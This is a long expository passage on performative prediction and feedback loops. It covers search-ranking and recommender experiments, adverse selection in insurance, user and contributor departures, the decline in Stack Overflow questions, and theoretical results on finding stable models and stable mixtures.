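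A follow-up music experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, found evidence of both patterns. The researchers reversed the popularity ranking and showed the false version to new participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, rearranged real Google and Bing search results to measure how a result's position affects clicks. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that chose an arrangement at random for each results page before it appeared. This added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for most people to notice. Over five months, the extension recorded 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

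| Change to the Google results page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | The original first result falls from 43% of clicks to 24% |
| Swap the first and third results | The original first result falls by 27 points, to about 16% |
| Swap the second and third results | The original second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| Swap the first and second results and add ads and shopping boxes | The original first result loses 66% of its clicks |

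The last row covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers could not add boxes, so they hid the existing ones for some of these searches and compared those searches with the rest.

In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable for a search engine that uses the same reordering rule for everyone. As in the example of the two songs, a system that ranked results only by clicks would largely keep whatever order it started with. Quality still mattered, because Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. A search engine could therefore work out which result people preferred by comparing clicks across random arrangements.

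Farina and Perdomo cite this experiment as evidence that distribution maps jump in practice. It shows that clicks change sharply when two results swap places. But the extension forced the swaps without changing any scores, so the experiment can't show how many searches a small update to Google's model would reorder.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. But the European Commission reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places. It had investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017.

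### Exposure or taste?

If a ranking changes only what people see, clicks return to their old pattern as soon as the old ranking returns, but if it changes people's tastes or habits, some of the effect remains. A distribution map without memory can represent the first kind of effect but not the second.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small model of the second kind. A viewer's watch time is the quality of the recommended video multiplied by the viewer's attention span. After each video, the attention span becomes half its old value plus the video's quality. With videos of quality 1, both attention span and watch time settle at 2. A single video of quality 0.5 then cuts watch time to 1. When quality returns to 1, watch time is 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. The same recommendation produces different data depending on what came before,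 although in this model the difference fades. Many recommenders ignore such effects and treat each viewer's preferences as fixed.

The search experiment shows a change in exposure but can't detect a change in taste, because its analysis assumes that rearranging one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next. The Yelp study shows that diners respond to displayed stars when choosing where to eat, but not whether their taste in food changed.

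The music experiments provide slightly more evidence because they recorded what people did after hearing a song. If popularity had made people like the songs much more, those who saw download counts should have downloaded a clearly larger share of the songs they heard.

| Share of listens that led to a download | Saw download counts | Saw no counts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 30.2% | 29.3% |
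| Second experiment | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Third experiment | 19.3% | 14.3% |

These percentages come from the published totals. For the second experiment, Salganik and Watts report 37.7% for people who saw no counts, which does not match their totals. In the first two experiments, the counts strongly affected what people listened to but hardly affected what they did next. The difference was larger in the third, but this doesn't necessarily mean that tastes changed, because the counts may have steered people towards songs they would have liked anyway. The experiments did not follow participants afterwards, so they can't show whether any change lasted.

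Recent field experiments that looked for changes in opinion have had mixed results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder posts on the social network X as they loaded. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on attitudes was real but small, and ten days are too few to show that it lasts.

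For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and deliberately slanted its political recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slant had little effect on people's views about policy. The exposure was brief, so the result is evidence against a rapid shift in opinion but not against a slow one.

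The clearest sign of a lasting effect comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, though their party loyalties did not detectably change. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the researchers turned it off.

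This resembles hysteresis, since removing the cause did not undo the change. It may help explain why earlier experiments that only turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. But comparing two feeds can't show whether opinions would have changed gradually or suddenly as the algorithm's influence increased.

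## When users, customers or contributors leave

A viewer who dislikes what a recommender shows can close the app for good. The platform then gets no more clicks from that viewer and fits its next model to the people who stayed. If the new model suits the next most dissatisfied viewers even less, they may leave too. Most of the people in the examples below react only to the price or model they face, unlike depositors in a bank run, who leave partly because they expect one another to. Departures in these examples can still lead to more departures, because each one changes the data for the next model.

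### An insurer that resets its price

Suppose an insurer charges everyone the same price and resets it each year to its customers' average cost. People's yearly costs lie between 0 and 1. Each person knows their own cost and will pay up to s more than that to avoid the risk. The average is the best single forecast of cost under squared error, so resetting the price is a form of retraining.

At a price of p, only people whose costs are at least p − s buy. When the price rises, the customers with the lowest costs leave first, so the average cost of the rest goes up. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

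If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the customers at price p have costs spread evenly from p − s to 1, so the next price is

p′ = (1 + p − s)/2.

The table follows an insurer with s = 0.2 that starts from the average cost of the whole population.

| Year | Price | Share of people who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 44% |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 40% |

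Each reset halves the distance to 0.8, so the feedback strength ρ is 0.5 and the classical theory covers this market. The outcome also changes gradually with s, because the share who end up insured is 2s for any s up to 0.5. Although convergence is smooth, 60% of customers still left, and all of them would have paid 0.2 more than their insurance cost to provide.

Suppose that half the people cost 0.2, the other half cost 0.8, and s is 0.31. The cheap group will pay up to 0.51, and the average cost is 0.5, so everyone stays. If the costly share rises to 52%, the price becomes 0.512, so the whole cheap group leaves at once and the next price is 0.8. Restoring the original shares doesn't bring the cheap group back, because the insurer now has only costly customers and keeps charging 0.8. This is an extreme form of hysteresis, since the price would stay at 0.8 even if the costly group shrank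 to a handful of people. With the original shares, the insurer could cut its price to 0.5, win everybody back and break even, but it couldn't learn this from its own records.

Those records would look better than before. When everyone was insured, the forecast of 0.5 had an average squared error of 0.09. After the cheap group leaves, every remaining customer costs exactly 0.8, so a forecast of 0.8 has no error. Performative risk includes only the people who are still in the data, so it is lower for the collapsed market than for the full one.

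The number of customers close to leaving determines whether a market unravels gradually or abruptly. Suppose a small price rise of δ drives out a share hδ of the customers. If each of them costs c and the average customer costs m, the average cost rises by about h(m − c)δ. At a settled price, m − c equals s, so the price is stable if hs is below 1. In the evenly spread market, h is 2.5 and hs is 0.5. In the market with two groups, half the customers have the same limit, so h is not finite at the price where they leave.

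If costs varied slightly within the low-cost group, the jump would disappear, but the collapse would be almost as fast. If those costs ranged evenly from 0.19 to 0.21, a price of 0.512 would drive out 60% of the group. The price would then rise to 0.64, and the rest of the group would leave a year later.

### Harvard's generous health plan

In 1995, Harvard University ran something close to this experiment on its own staff when it stopped paying more towards expensive health plans than towards cheap ones. Cutler and Reber (1998) studied the effects in *Paying for Health Insurance*. Harvard's most generous plan gave members a wide choice of doctors. The table gives the prices for a family on a middle salary, in 1995 dollars. The 1995 enrolment figure comes from *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998).

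| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for the generous plan | $6,395 | $6,238 | $7,251 |
| Extra cost to the employee, compared with an average cheaper plan | $519 | $1,017 | $2,167 |
| Share of employees in the generous plan | 20% | 15% | 8% |

Harvard's new policy caused the first rise in the extra cost, and adverse selection caused much of the second. The people who left were younger than those who stayed. The insurer lost money on the sicker group that remained, so it raised the premium by 16%. The members who then left had cost an average of $1,893 in 1995, compared with $2,648 for those who stayed. After another loss in 1996, Harvard and the insurer closed the plan. A cheaper plan from the same insurer also raised its premium by 16% after a loss. Two-thirds of its members left, and they had used 23% fewer services than the plan's average member.

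Employees responded to the extra cost without a jump. Cutler and Reber estimate that a 1% rise in that cost reduced enrolment by about 0.3% in the first year of the reform and 0.6% in the second, and these price effects explain the whole fall. In the working paper of the same name, they put the long-run response at three times the short-run one, because of selection (Cutler and Reber, 1996). In a linear loop that ratio is 1/(1 − L), so L is about two-thirds. That is considerable feedback, but the price would still settle. The abrupt step at the end was a decision by two institutions to close the plan, which shows that neither side wanted to keep looking for a stable price but does not prove that there was none.

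Cutler and Reber estimate that the collapse caused a loss from adverse selection equal to 2–4% of what Harvard had been spending on insurance. The reform also cut premiums by 5–8%, mostly at the expense of insurers' profits, so Harvard gained even though society as a whole did not.

Cutler and Zeckhauser compare Harvard with the agency that insures Massachusetts state employees. The agency's generous plan also attracted sicker people, and families who left it had cost 32% less than its average family. But the plan's share of enrolment fell only from about 30% to 27% between 1990 and 1997. The state paid 90% of the premium for whichever plan an employee chose, and later 85%. Employees therefore paid only a small part of each premium increase and had less reason to leave, which probably explains much of the difference. The agency also managed the plan's costs tightly, so the comparison doesn't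 isolate the effect of the subsidy. Subsidies also weaken the pressure on insurers to keep prices down. Premiums for the cheaper plans fell by 9.7% a year at Harvard between 1994 and 1996, compared with 2.9% at the state agency. Both papers favour *risk adjustment*, in which the employer pays more to plans that attract sicker people.

Departures can also destabilise the plan that people move to. In an example from Cutler and Zeckhauser, high-risk employees cost $100 in a generous plan and $70 in a moderate one, while low-risk employees cost $60 and $40. The generous plan is worth an extra $40 to high-risk employees and an extra $15 to low-risk employees. If each group starts in the plan that suits it, the generous plan's premium is $100 and the moderate plan's is $40. The $60 gap exceeds the extra $40 that high-risk employees place on the generous plan, so they all switch to the moderate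 one.

The employees who switch to the moderate plan stay there if they make up less than two-thirds of all employees. If they make up more, they push the moderate premium above $60, and the generous plan is worth its price again. Once they return to it, the moderate premium falls back to $40, and they switch again. If everyone reacts to last year's prices, the switching continues indefinitely, as it does with the drivers who respond to a traffic forecast.

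### Users whom the model serves badly

People can also leave because of a model's mistakes. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recogniser that often misunderstands a minority accent. Frustrated speakers stop using it, the next version has fewer recordings of their accent, and it may serve the remaining ones worse. In their model, group k has λₖ users, and after each round

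new λₖ = λₖ·ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls smoothly as the loss rises.

Suppose the service makes a single prediction for two groups of equal size, one needing −1 and the other 1. Under squared error the best prediction is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the share who stay is e^(−loss), this outcome is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards what it needs, so it keeps more of its users and grows larger. By the formula above, a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round, and the service ends up fitting one group almost perfectly.

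Under absolute error, the same service tips immediately. The best prediction is now the median, which jumps to −1 as soon as the group that needs −1 has any majority. The other group's loss doubles, and its share of users falls from 50% to 32% in one round and to 20% after three. Each group's retention changes smoothly with its loss, so the jump comes entirely from how the service fits its prediction. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no assumption about retention could make the equal outcome stable in this case.

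One remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the observed one. The developer chooses the smallest minority share to protect, say 10%, but doesn't need to know who belongs to the minority. Training then ignores data points with a loss below some level η and penalises the square of any excess above it. Any group that makes up at least 10% of the data is one of the mixes covered, so its average loss can't exceed the worst-case loss that training minimises. With absolute error and a 90% to 10% split between groups, ordinary training predicts about −1, while robust training predicts close to 0.

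The protection lasts from round to round if the minority starts above the chosen share and makes up more than that share of newcomers, and if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round. Hashimoto and colleagues say the last condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulated classification task, two groups started with equal numbers and equal accuracy, but random fluctuations made ordinary training fail for one of them after about 300 rounds on most runs. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. The method can't distinguish a badly served minority from errors or malicious data, which also produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

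The researchers also tested an autocomplete system for tweets with 1,000 online workers, who typed other people's tweets in either African-American English or Standard-American English. Robust training raised the share of minority-dialect users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with only a slight drop for the majority. The workers answered a survey question about whether they would continue, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from those answers. The experiment therefore shows that the training method affects satisfaction, but the spiral of departures was only simulated.

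Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, argue that protecting the worst-served group one round at a time is short-sighted. For example, a service that lost all its groups at the same rate would show no growing disparity, even if it eventually had no users left. They instead plan a sequence of models that aims to bring every group's participation close to 100%. This did better than the round-by-round methods in their simulations. However, planning requires a model of how users respond to errors, which a real service would have to estimate from the users it still has.

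### Contributors to a shared model

Hospitals or companies sometimes train a model together because each has too little data. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows that adverse selection can break up such a group, and compares this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons". Buyers who can't judge a car's quality offer an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw and the average falls.

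In a simplified version of their model, suppose three hospitals have 99 records each, and a model's error is 1/√(1 + n) plus the average bias of its data, where n is the number of records. The hospitals' biases are 0, 0.05 and 0.20. If all three pool their records, the error is 0.14. The first hospital can get 0.10 alone, so it leaves. The error for the other two rises to 0.20. The second hospital can get 0.15 alone, so it leaves too, and the hospital with the most biased data is left alone with an error of 0.30. The second hospital left only because the first did, since the original group's error of 0.14 was lower than the 0.15 it could get alone.

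Capitaine and colleagues prove that if the organiser asks participants how good their data are and relies on their answers to plan, the group ends up either empty or with only the worst contributor in it. An organiser who can pay participants can prevent this with a standard mechanism from economics. For cases without payments, they design a scheme that uses statistical checks on the data. With high probability, it makes full participation an equilibrium, so no participant gains by being the only one to leave. Other equilibria may exist, so the scheme can sustain a full group but doesn't guarantee that one will re-form after it breaks up.

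Rules and penalties can have a similar effect. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train a shared model without moving their data. In their model, participation in each round is a function of participation in the previous round, as in Granovetter's model of a riot. A small change in the strength of sanctions can then set off what they call domino-style exits. Their evidence comes from simulations and a standard image-recognition task, not a real consortium.

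### Creators and their audiences

A video platform can lose both viewers and creators. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform where users leave for good if a recommended creator is too far from their tastes, and creators leave for good if their audience is too small.

Suppose a platform has 100 users and four creators, each of whom is the favourite of 25 users and needs an audience of 30 to stay. If the platform shows every user their favourite, all four creators quit and the users have nothing to watch. If users will accept a second choice, the platform can drop one creator and divide that creator's fans among the other three. The other three creators and all the users then stay. Showing every user their favourite would have kept all four creators if each needed an audience of 25, but would lose them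 all if each needed 26.

Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that recommending each user's favourite creators can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best long-run plan. That plan is hard to find, but if only creators can leave, an efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best total engagement. If users can leave too, finding a plan within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. Their most practical suggestion is to start with the creators who have the fewest potential fans and give them as many viewers as possible. This worked well in simulations, although the model assumes that the platform knows everybody's tastes exactly.

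The real cases they mention are only suggestive. The singer Neil Young left Spotify in January 2022, and the company lost $4 billion in market value, but Young left for reasons unrelated to recommendations, and it is conjecture that smaller artists and their listeners followed him. They also cite a study of the streaming site Twitch, which found that when a star left, viewing fell in the star's categories and smaller creators of similar content made less of it. This is better evidence that departures spread, though a ranking model didn't cause those departures either.

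### One user who may leave for good

Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, show that a platform gains nothing by gradually testing for each person's limit if the limit is fixed and anyone pushed past it leaves for good. Suppose a newsletter earns the same amount from every email, and subscribers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10 emails a week. The platform knows this spread but not any individual's limit. Sending x emails a week keeps a share 1 − x/10 of subscribers, so income is proportional to x(1 − x/10), which is highest at x = 5. The best policy is to send five emails a week from the start and lose half the subscribers immediately.

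A platform gains nothing by starting at three emails and working up. Learning that a subscriber tolerates three only rules out limits below three, and people with those limits would leave under any higher number anyway. If five is the best choice after learning this, it was already the best choice at the start. This result doesn't depend on how much the platform values the future.

The conclusion changes if limits vary from week to week or if annoyed users sometimes give the platform another chance. In the second case, Johari and Schmit find that the best policy is for the platform to experiment until it is confident enough and then settle on one level. A platform that doesn't know the spread of limits can also learn it from successive users, but it drives some of them away in the process, and its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of users.

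### Programmers who stopped asking questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the number of new questions, taken from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT appeared in November) | 1,336,266 |
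| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports even lower recent figures of 969 questions in September 2026 and 808 from 1 to 24 October, compared with more than 207,000 in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably even steeper. Recent monthly counts are less certain. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and Cornelißen reports 1,705.

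Questions on Stack Overflow were already declining before ChatGPT, falling by 28% between 2020 and 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* partly attributes this to moderators closing many beginners' questions. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content disrupted the site, so AI alone can't explain the whole decline after 2022. But users had complained about moderation for years before ChatGPT, and the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, so those complaints don't explain why the decline then accelerated to 41%, 49% and 73% in successive years. Programmers' switch to chatbots is the most plausible main cause of that acceleration.

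It is less clear whether departures caused further departures. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share who did not use them fell by 32% and then by 45%, while the number of questions fell by 49% and then by 73%. Questions would fall faster than the share of non-users if a quieter site were less worth visiting, but also if chatbots improved and people used them more heavily. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

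Studies differ on who left. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes work by Junlei Du and co-authors on seven Stack Exchange communities. In the communities where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, while committed regulars barely changed. Because the decline is linked to how well AI answers, it is better evidence of AI's influence than the overall counts. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. The two studies cover different sites and define experienced users differently, so both could be right. Either kind of loss could lead to further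 losses, because newcomers supply the questions and future experts, and experts supply the answers that attract newcomers.

This case differs from the insurer's because people left Stack Overflow for a better service, which had learned partly from the site's archive, and not because a model the site had trained on their data served them badly. If chatbots need new questions and answers to keep up with new programming tools, their success could eventually reduce their own accuracy. The steady rise in their use up to 2025 gives no sign that developers had noticed such a decline. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the site's head of community rejects talk of its death, arguing that critics have mistaken "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself. That is a fair point about the archive, which people and chatbots can still use, but the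 archive doesn't replace the questions that people no longer post.

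## Which stability guarantees survive

When drivers change roads together, depositors run on a bank or customers leave, the feedback strength ρ can rise above 1 or become infinite, and the contraction proof no longer applies. Some guarantees still hold, a few for every possible response, but they are weaker than the guarantee of a single model that retraining leaves unchanged.

### Finding one stable model

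Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists at any finite ρ if the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded. With one parameter, a stable model is also easy to find, even where retraining fails to reach one. Suppose a forecast must lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster publishes ½ and checks the mean outcome. If the mean is above ½, a stable forecast lies between ½ and 1, so the forecaster tries ¾ next. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials locate a stable forecast to within a thousandth.

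With many parameters, one trial no longer rules out half of the remaining models. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way links, in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. You know a point where a path starts, and the path must end somewhere, but it may first pass through exponentially many points. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it.

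The best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. A stable model is similar to a Nash equilibrium, because it is the best response to the data and the data are the population's response to it. An efficient method for finding stable models would also find Nash equilibria efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

The translation is short. Let the data be a single point g(θ) and use squared error, so that retraining replaces θ with g(θ) and ρ equals the sensitivity of g. Now take any hard fixed-point problem, in which the task is to find a θ with T(θ) = θ, and set

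g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

The stable models are exactly the solutions of the original problem, but a small λ brings ρ close to 1. If T can increase distances by a factor of up to 11, λ = 0.01 gives a ρ of at most 0.99 + 0.11 = 1.1. With this λ, retraining moves each model only a hundredth as far as T would, so to solve the original problem with the same accuracy, the learner must find a model that retraining moves a hundred times less.

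The value of ρ at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the error ε the learner will accept. When each parameter lies between 0 and 1, the problem is already hard for values of ρ up to about 1 + 68ε, which is 1.07 for ε = 0.001. This holds even with squared error and a response that is linear apart from a constant. Such a problem would only require solving linear equations if the parameters had no limits, but the limits mean the learner also has to work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

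PPAD-hard problems are believed, but not proved, to have no efficient solution. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on this belief. It applies when the learner can try any model and see exactly what retraining on its data would return. In the worst case, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed error. Faster computers would not help, because each trial is a deployment.

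At ρ = 1 the problem is still tractable, although plain retraining can fail. Starting from a forecast of 0, a self-negating lender with a = 12 and L = −1 alternates between 0 and 12. Halpern iteration instead averages each retrained model with the starting model, which gets a weight of ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on. From the same start, it produces 6, 4, 6, 4.8, 6, 5.1 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 6. The number of iterations it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε.

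Efficient methods still exist when ρ is slightly above 1. The algorithm by Anagnostides and colleagues works for ρ up to 1 plus an amount proportional to ε⁴, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. A slower method that they cite, by Jelena Diakonikolas, works up to an excess proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, these excesses are 0.00000001 and 0.01 for ε = 0.01. Estimates of ρ from real data would rarely be precise enough to show that a problem falls within either range.

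These hardness results all concern the worst case. The self-fulfilling logistic response with k = 8 has a ρ of 2, yet plain retraining still converges. For strategic classification, Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness only when the decision-maker also sets the cost of adjusting, for example through audits. They leave open whether stable models are hard to find in the ordinary version, and suspect they may be easier to find there.

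### Choosing among models at random

At a jump there may be nothing to find. No single forecast is stable for the traffic service whose road jams when the forecast is at most ½ and stays clear otherwise. But the service could choose its forecast at random. A *stable mixture* is a random choice among models such that no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture brings about. It is stable to within ε if, for every single model θ′,

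E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + ε,

where, on both sides, θ comes from the mixture and z comes from D(θ).

Suppose the service tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to publish 0.50 or 0.52. The road jams on the days with the lower forecast, which is about half of them. The best single forecast is therefore 0.50, with an average squared error of 0.25. The service's error is 0.26, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01. Moving the second forecast closer to 0.50 reduces this gap but can't eliminate it, because the road clears only if that forecast is above 0.50. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo use a similar example to prove that exact stability may be impossible even with a mixture. They also show that, for convex losses, mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it.

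The definition assumes that people respond to the model drawn, not to the probabilities used to draw it. A school that acts on each student's score could draw a separate model for every student. The traffic service must draw one model a day for all drivers, because their choices affect one another.

### Why no-regret learning produces a stable mixture

In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo show how to find such a mixture without knowing anything about the response. The learner deploys a model θₜ in each round, observes one data point zₜ from D(θₜ) and updates the model. After T rounds, its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

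Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A *no-regret algorithm* keeps total regret growing more slowly than T, whatever data arrive. An equal mixture of the T deployed models is provably stable to within Regret/T. The proof compares the mixture with any fixed model θ*.

1. The mixture's expected disadvantage against θ* is the average, over the rounds, of the expected difference in loss between θₜ and θ* on data from D(θₜ).
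2. In each round, the learner observes this difference on only one data point. The expected difference equals the observed one plus a sampling error.
3. The observed differences average at most Regret/T. This holds even though the data depend on the learner's models, because a no-regret guarantee covers data chosen by an opponent who has already seen the current model.
4. The algorithm is deterministic, so the past data fix θₜ before zₜ is drawn. Given the past, each sampling error is therefore zero on average. The running total of such errors is called a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, with an expected value of zero.

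The remaining term is Regret/T. The proof never compares D(θ) with D(θ′), so the response can jump anywhere. It doesn't use sensitivity or ρ, but it does need a bounded loss so that the averages exist.

The result holds on average over possible runs. In any one run, the learner could afterwards pick out a rival that did better by luck. Farina and Perdomo cover this case with a second bound, which holds with high probability if the loss changes at a limited rate as the model changes. This bound adds a term that shrinks only as 1/√T, and they leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

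Regret/T falls at a rate that depends on the loss. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss and D the largest distance between two models.

- **Convex losses.** Gradient descent with steps that shrink as 1/√t gives 1.5GD/√T.
- **Strongly convex losses, with curvature γ.** Gradient descent with steps of 1/(γt) gives G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT). Retraining on all past data gives the same bound.
- **Squared error or log loss in a linear model with d parameters.** These losses are not strongly convex, because one data point constrains only one combination of the parameters. A method called online Newton step still achieves a rate proportional to d(ln T)/T.

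For a single forecast between 0 and 1 under squared error, G and γ are both 2 and D is 1. The first bound is then 3/√T and the second is (1 + ln T)/T. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 90,000 rounds under the first bound and about 770 under the second. A service that updates daily could finish 770 rounds in just over two years, but a lender that retrains once a year would need 770 years.

The same proof works for several learners who affect one another's data, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm. An earlier guarantee by Narang and colleagues required the squares of the learners' feedback strengths to add up to less than 1, which fails for 25 lenders with strengths of 0.2 each. The new guarantee has no such limit, but it applies to the learners' joint history. To reproduce the stable mixture, all the lenders would have to redeploy their models from the same randomly chosen round. If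 each lender picked its own round independently, the result might not be stable.

### The traffic forecast with a longer memory

Retraining on only the latest data makes the traffic forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the service retrains on all past data instead, its forecast is the share of past days with a jam. Starting from 0, it publishes

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

The forecasts alternate between ½, which causes a jam, and values slightly above ½, which keep the road clear. (Farina and Perdomo print a formula that approaches ½ from below, but the rule they state gives this sequence.) The next table shows how close the equal mixture of all forecasts so far comes to stability.

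| Rounds | Actual gap | Guaranteed gap, (1 + ln T)/T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

After 1,000 days, 97% of the forecasts have been within 0.01 of ½. The average error approaches ¼, compared with 1 for a service that retrains on only the latest data.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the last model. In this example the forecasts converge to ½, which is not stable. If the service stopped learning on day 1,000, with a forecast of 0.5005, the road would always be clear, and a forecast of 0 would match those outcomes perfectly. To keep the guarantee, the service has to keep updating or keep drawing from its past forecasts. In other problems the models may never converge, because a limit on average regret doesn't stop them from changing.

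### Stability through calibration

Perdomo's earlier result on jumps covers predictions that change outcomes but not features, and it relies on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, for example on about 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 70%.

Perdomo uses a stronger condition called *multicalibration*. Let p be the forecast for a person with features x, and let y be the outcome. For every function c in a chosen collection of tests, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be within ε of zero. For instance, a test that equals 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else checks whether forecasts for the older group are too high or too low on average.

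Some algebra shows why this leads to stability. Compare the forecast p with a rival rule h, using half the squared error:

½(p − y)² − ½(h − y)² = (h − p)(y − p) − ½(h − p)².

The last term can only favour the forecaster. The first term equals (h − ½)(y − p) minus (p − ½)(y − p). If the forecasts pass the tests c = h − ½ and c = p − ½ to within ε, the rival can therefore beat the forecaster by at most 2ε on the data the forecasts bring about. Perdomo states this result for binary outcomes.

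An algorithm by Vovk and co-authors can produce such forecasts. For each candidate forecast, it adds up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present person and candidate. It then chooses the candidate that makes this total zero, or forecasts 0 or 1 if the total never crosses zero, so the next error, whatever its sign, doesn't reinforce the accumulated ones. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the past rules at random for each new person, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/√n.

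The random choice is necessary at a jump. In Perdomo's example, the event has a probability of p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. If a forecaster publishes 0.500 and 0.501 equally often, the event happens 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, respectively, and the average outcome matches the average forecast. But the forecasts of exactly 0.500, taken alone, are still off by one percentage point. The guarantee therefore covers only tests that change continuously with p.

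This approach suits a health forecast based on a patient's past records, which the forecast can't change. It doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get a better score, but the no-regret result does.

### Fewer deployments

A no-regret algorithm deploys a new model for every update. Large platforms can collect plenty of data in a day but may release only a few dozen models a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo therefore look for a stable mixture with as few releases as possible. Their method assumes a convex loss and works by elimination:

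1. Deploy a model near the centre of the region of models still under consideration. Collect a batch of data and estimate the gradient of the average loss at that model.
2. Discard the side of the region on which the gradient points uphill. Because the loss is convex, no model there could have done better on that batch.
3. Repeat until the region is too small to contain a model that clearly beats every deployed model on the data it brought about.
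4. Calculate how often to use each deployed model. This step needs no more deployments.

The last step uses the minimax theorem from game theory. For every rival model, at least one deployed model does nearly as well or better on the data that results from its own deployment. The theorem then guarantees a single weighting of the deployed models that no rival beats by more than the allowed error.

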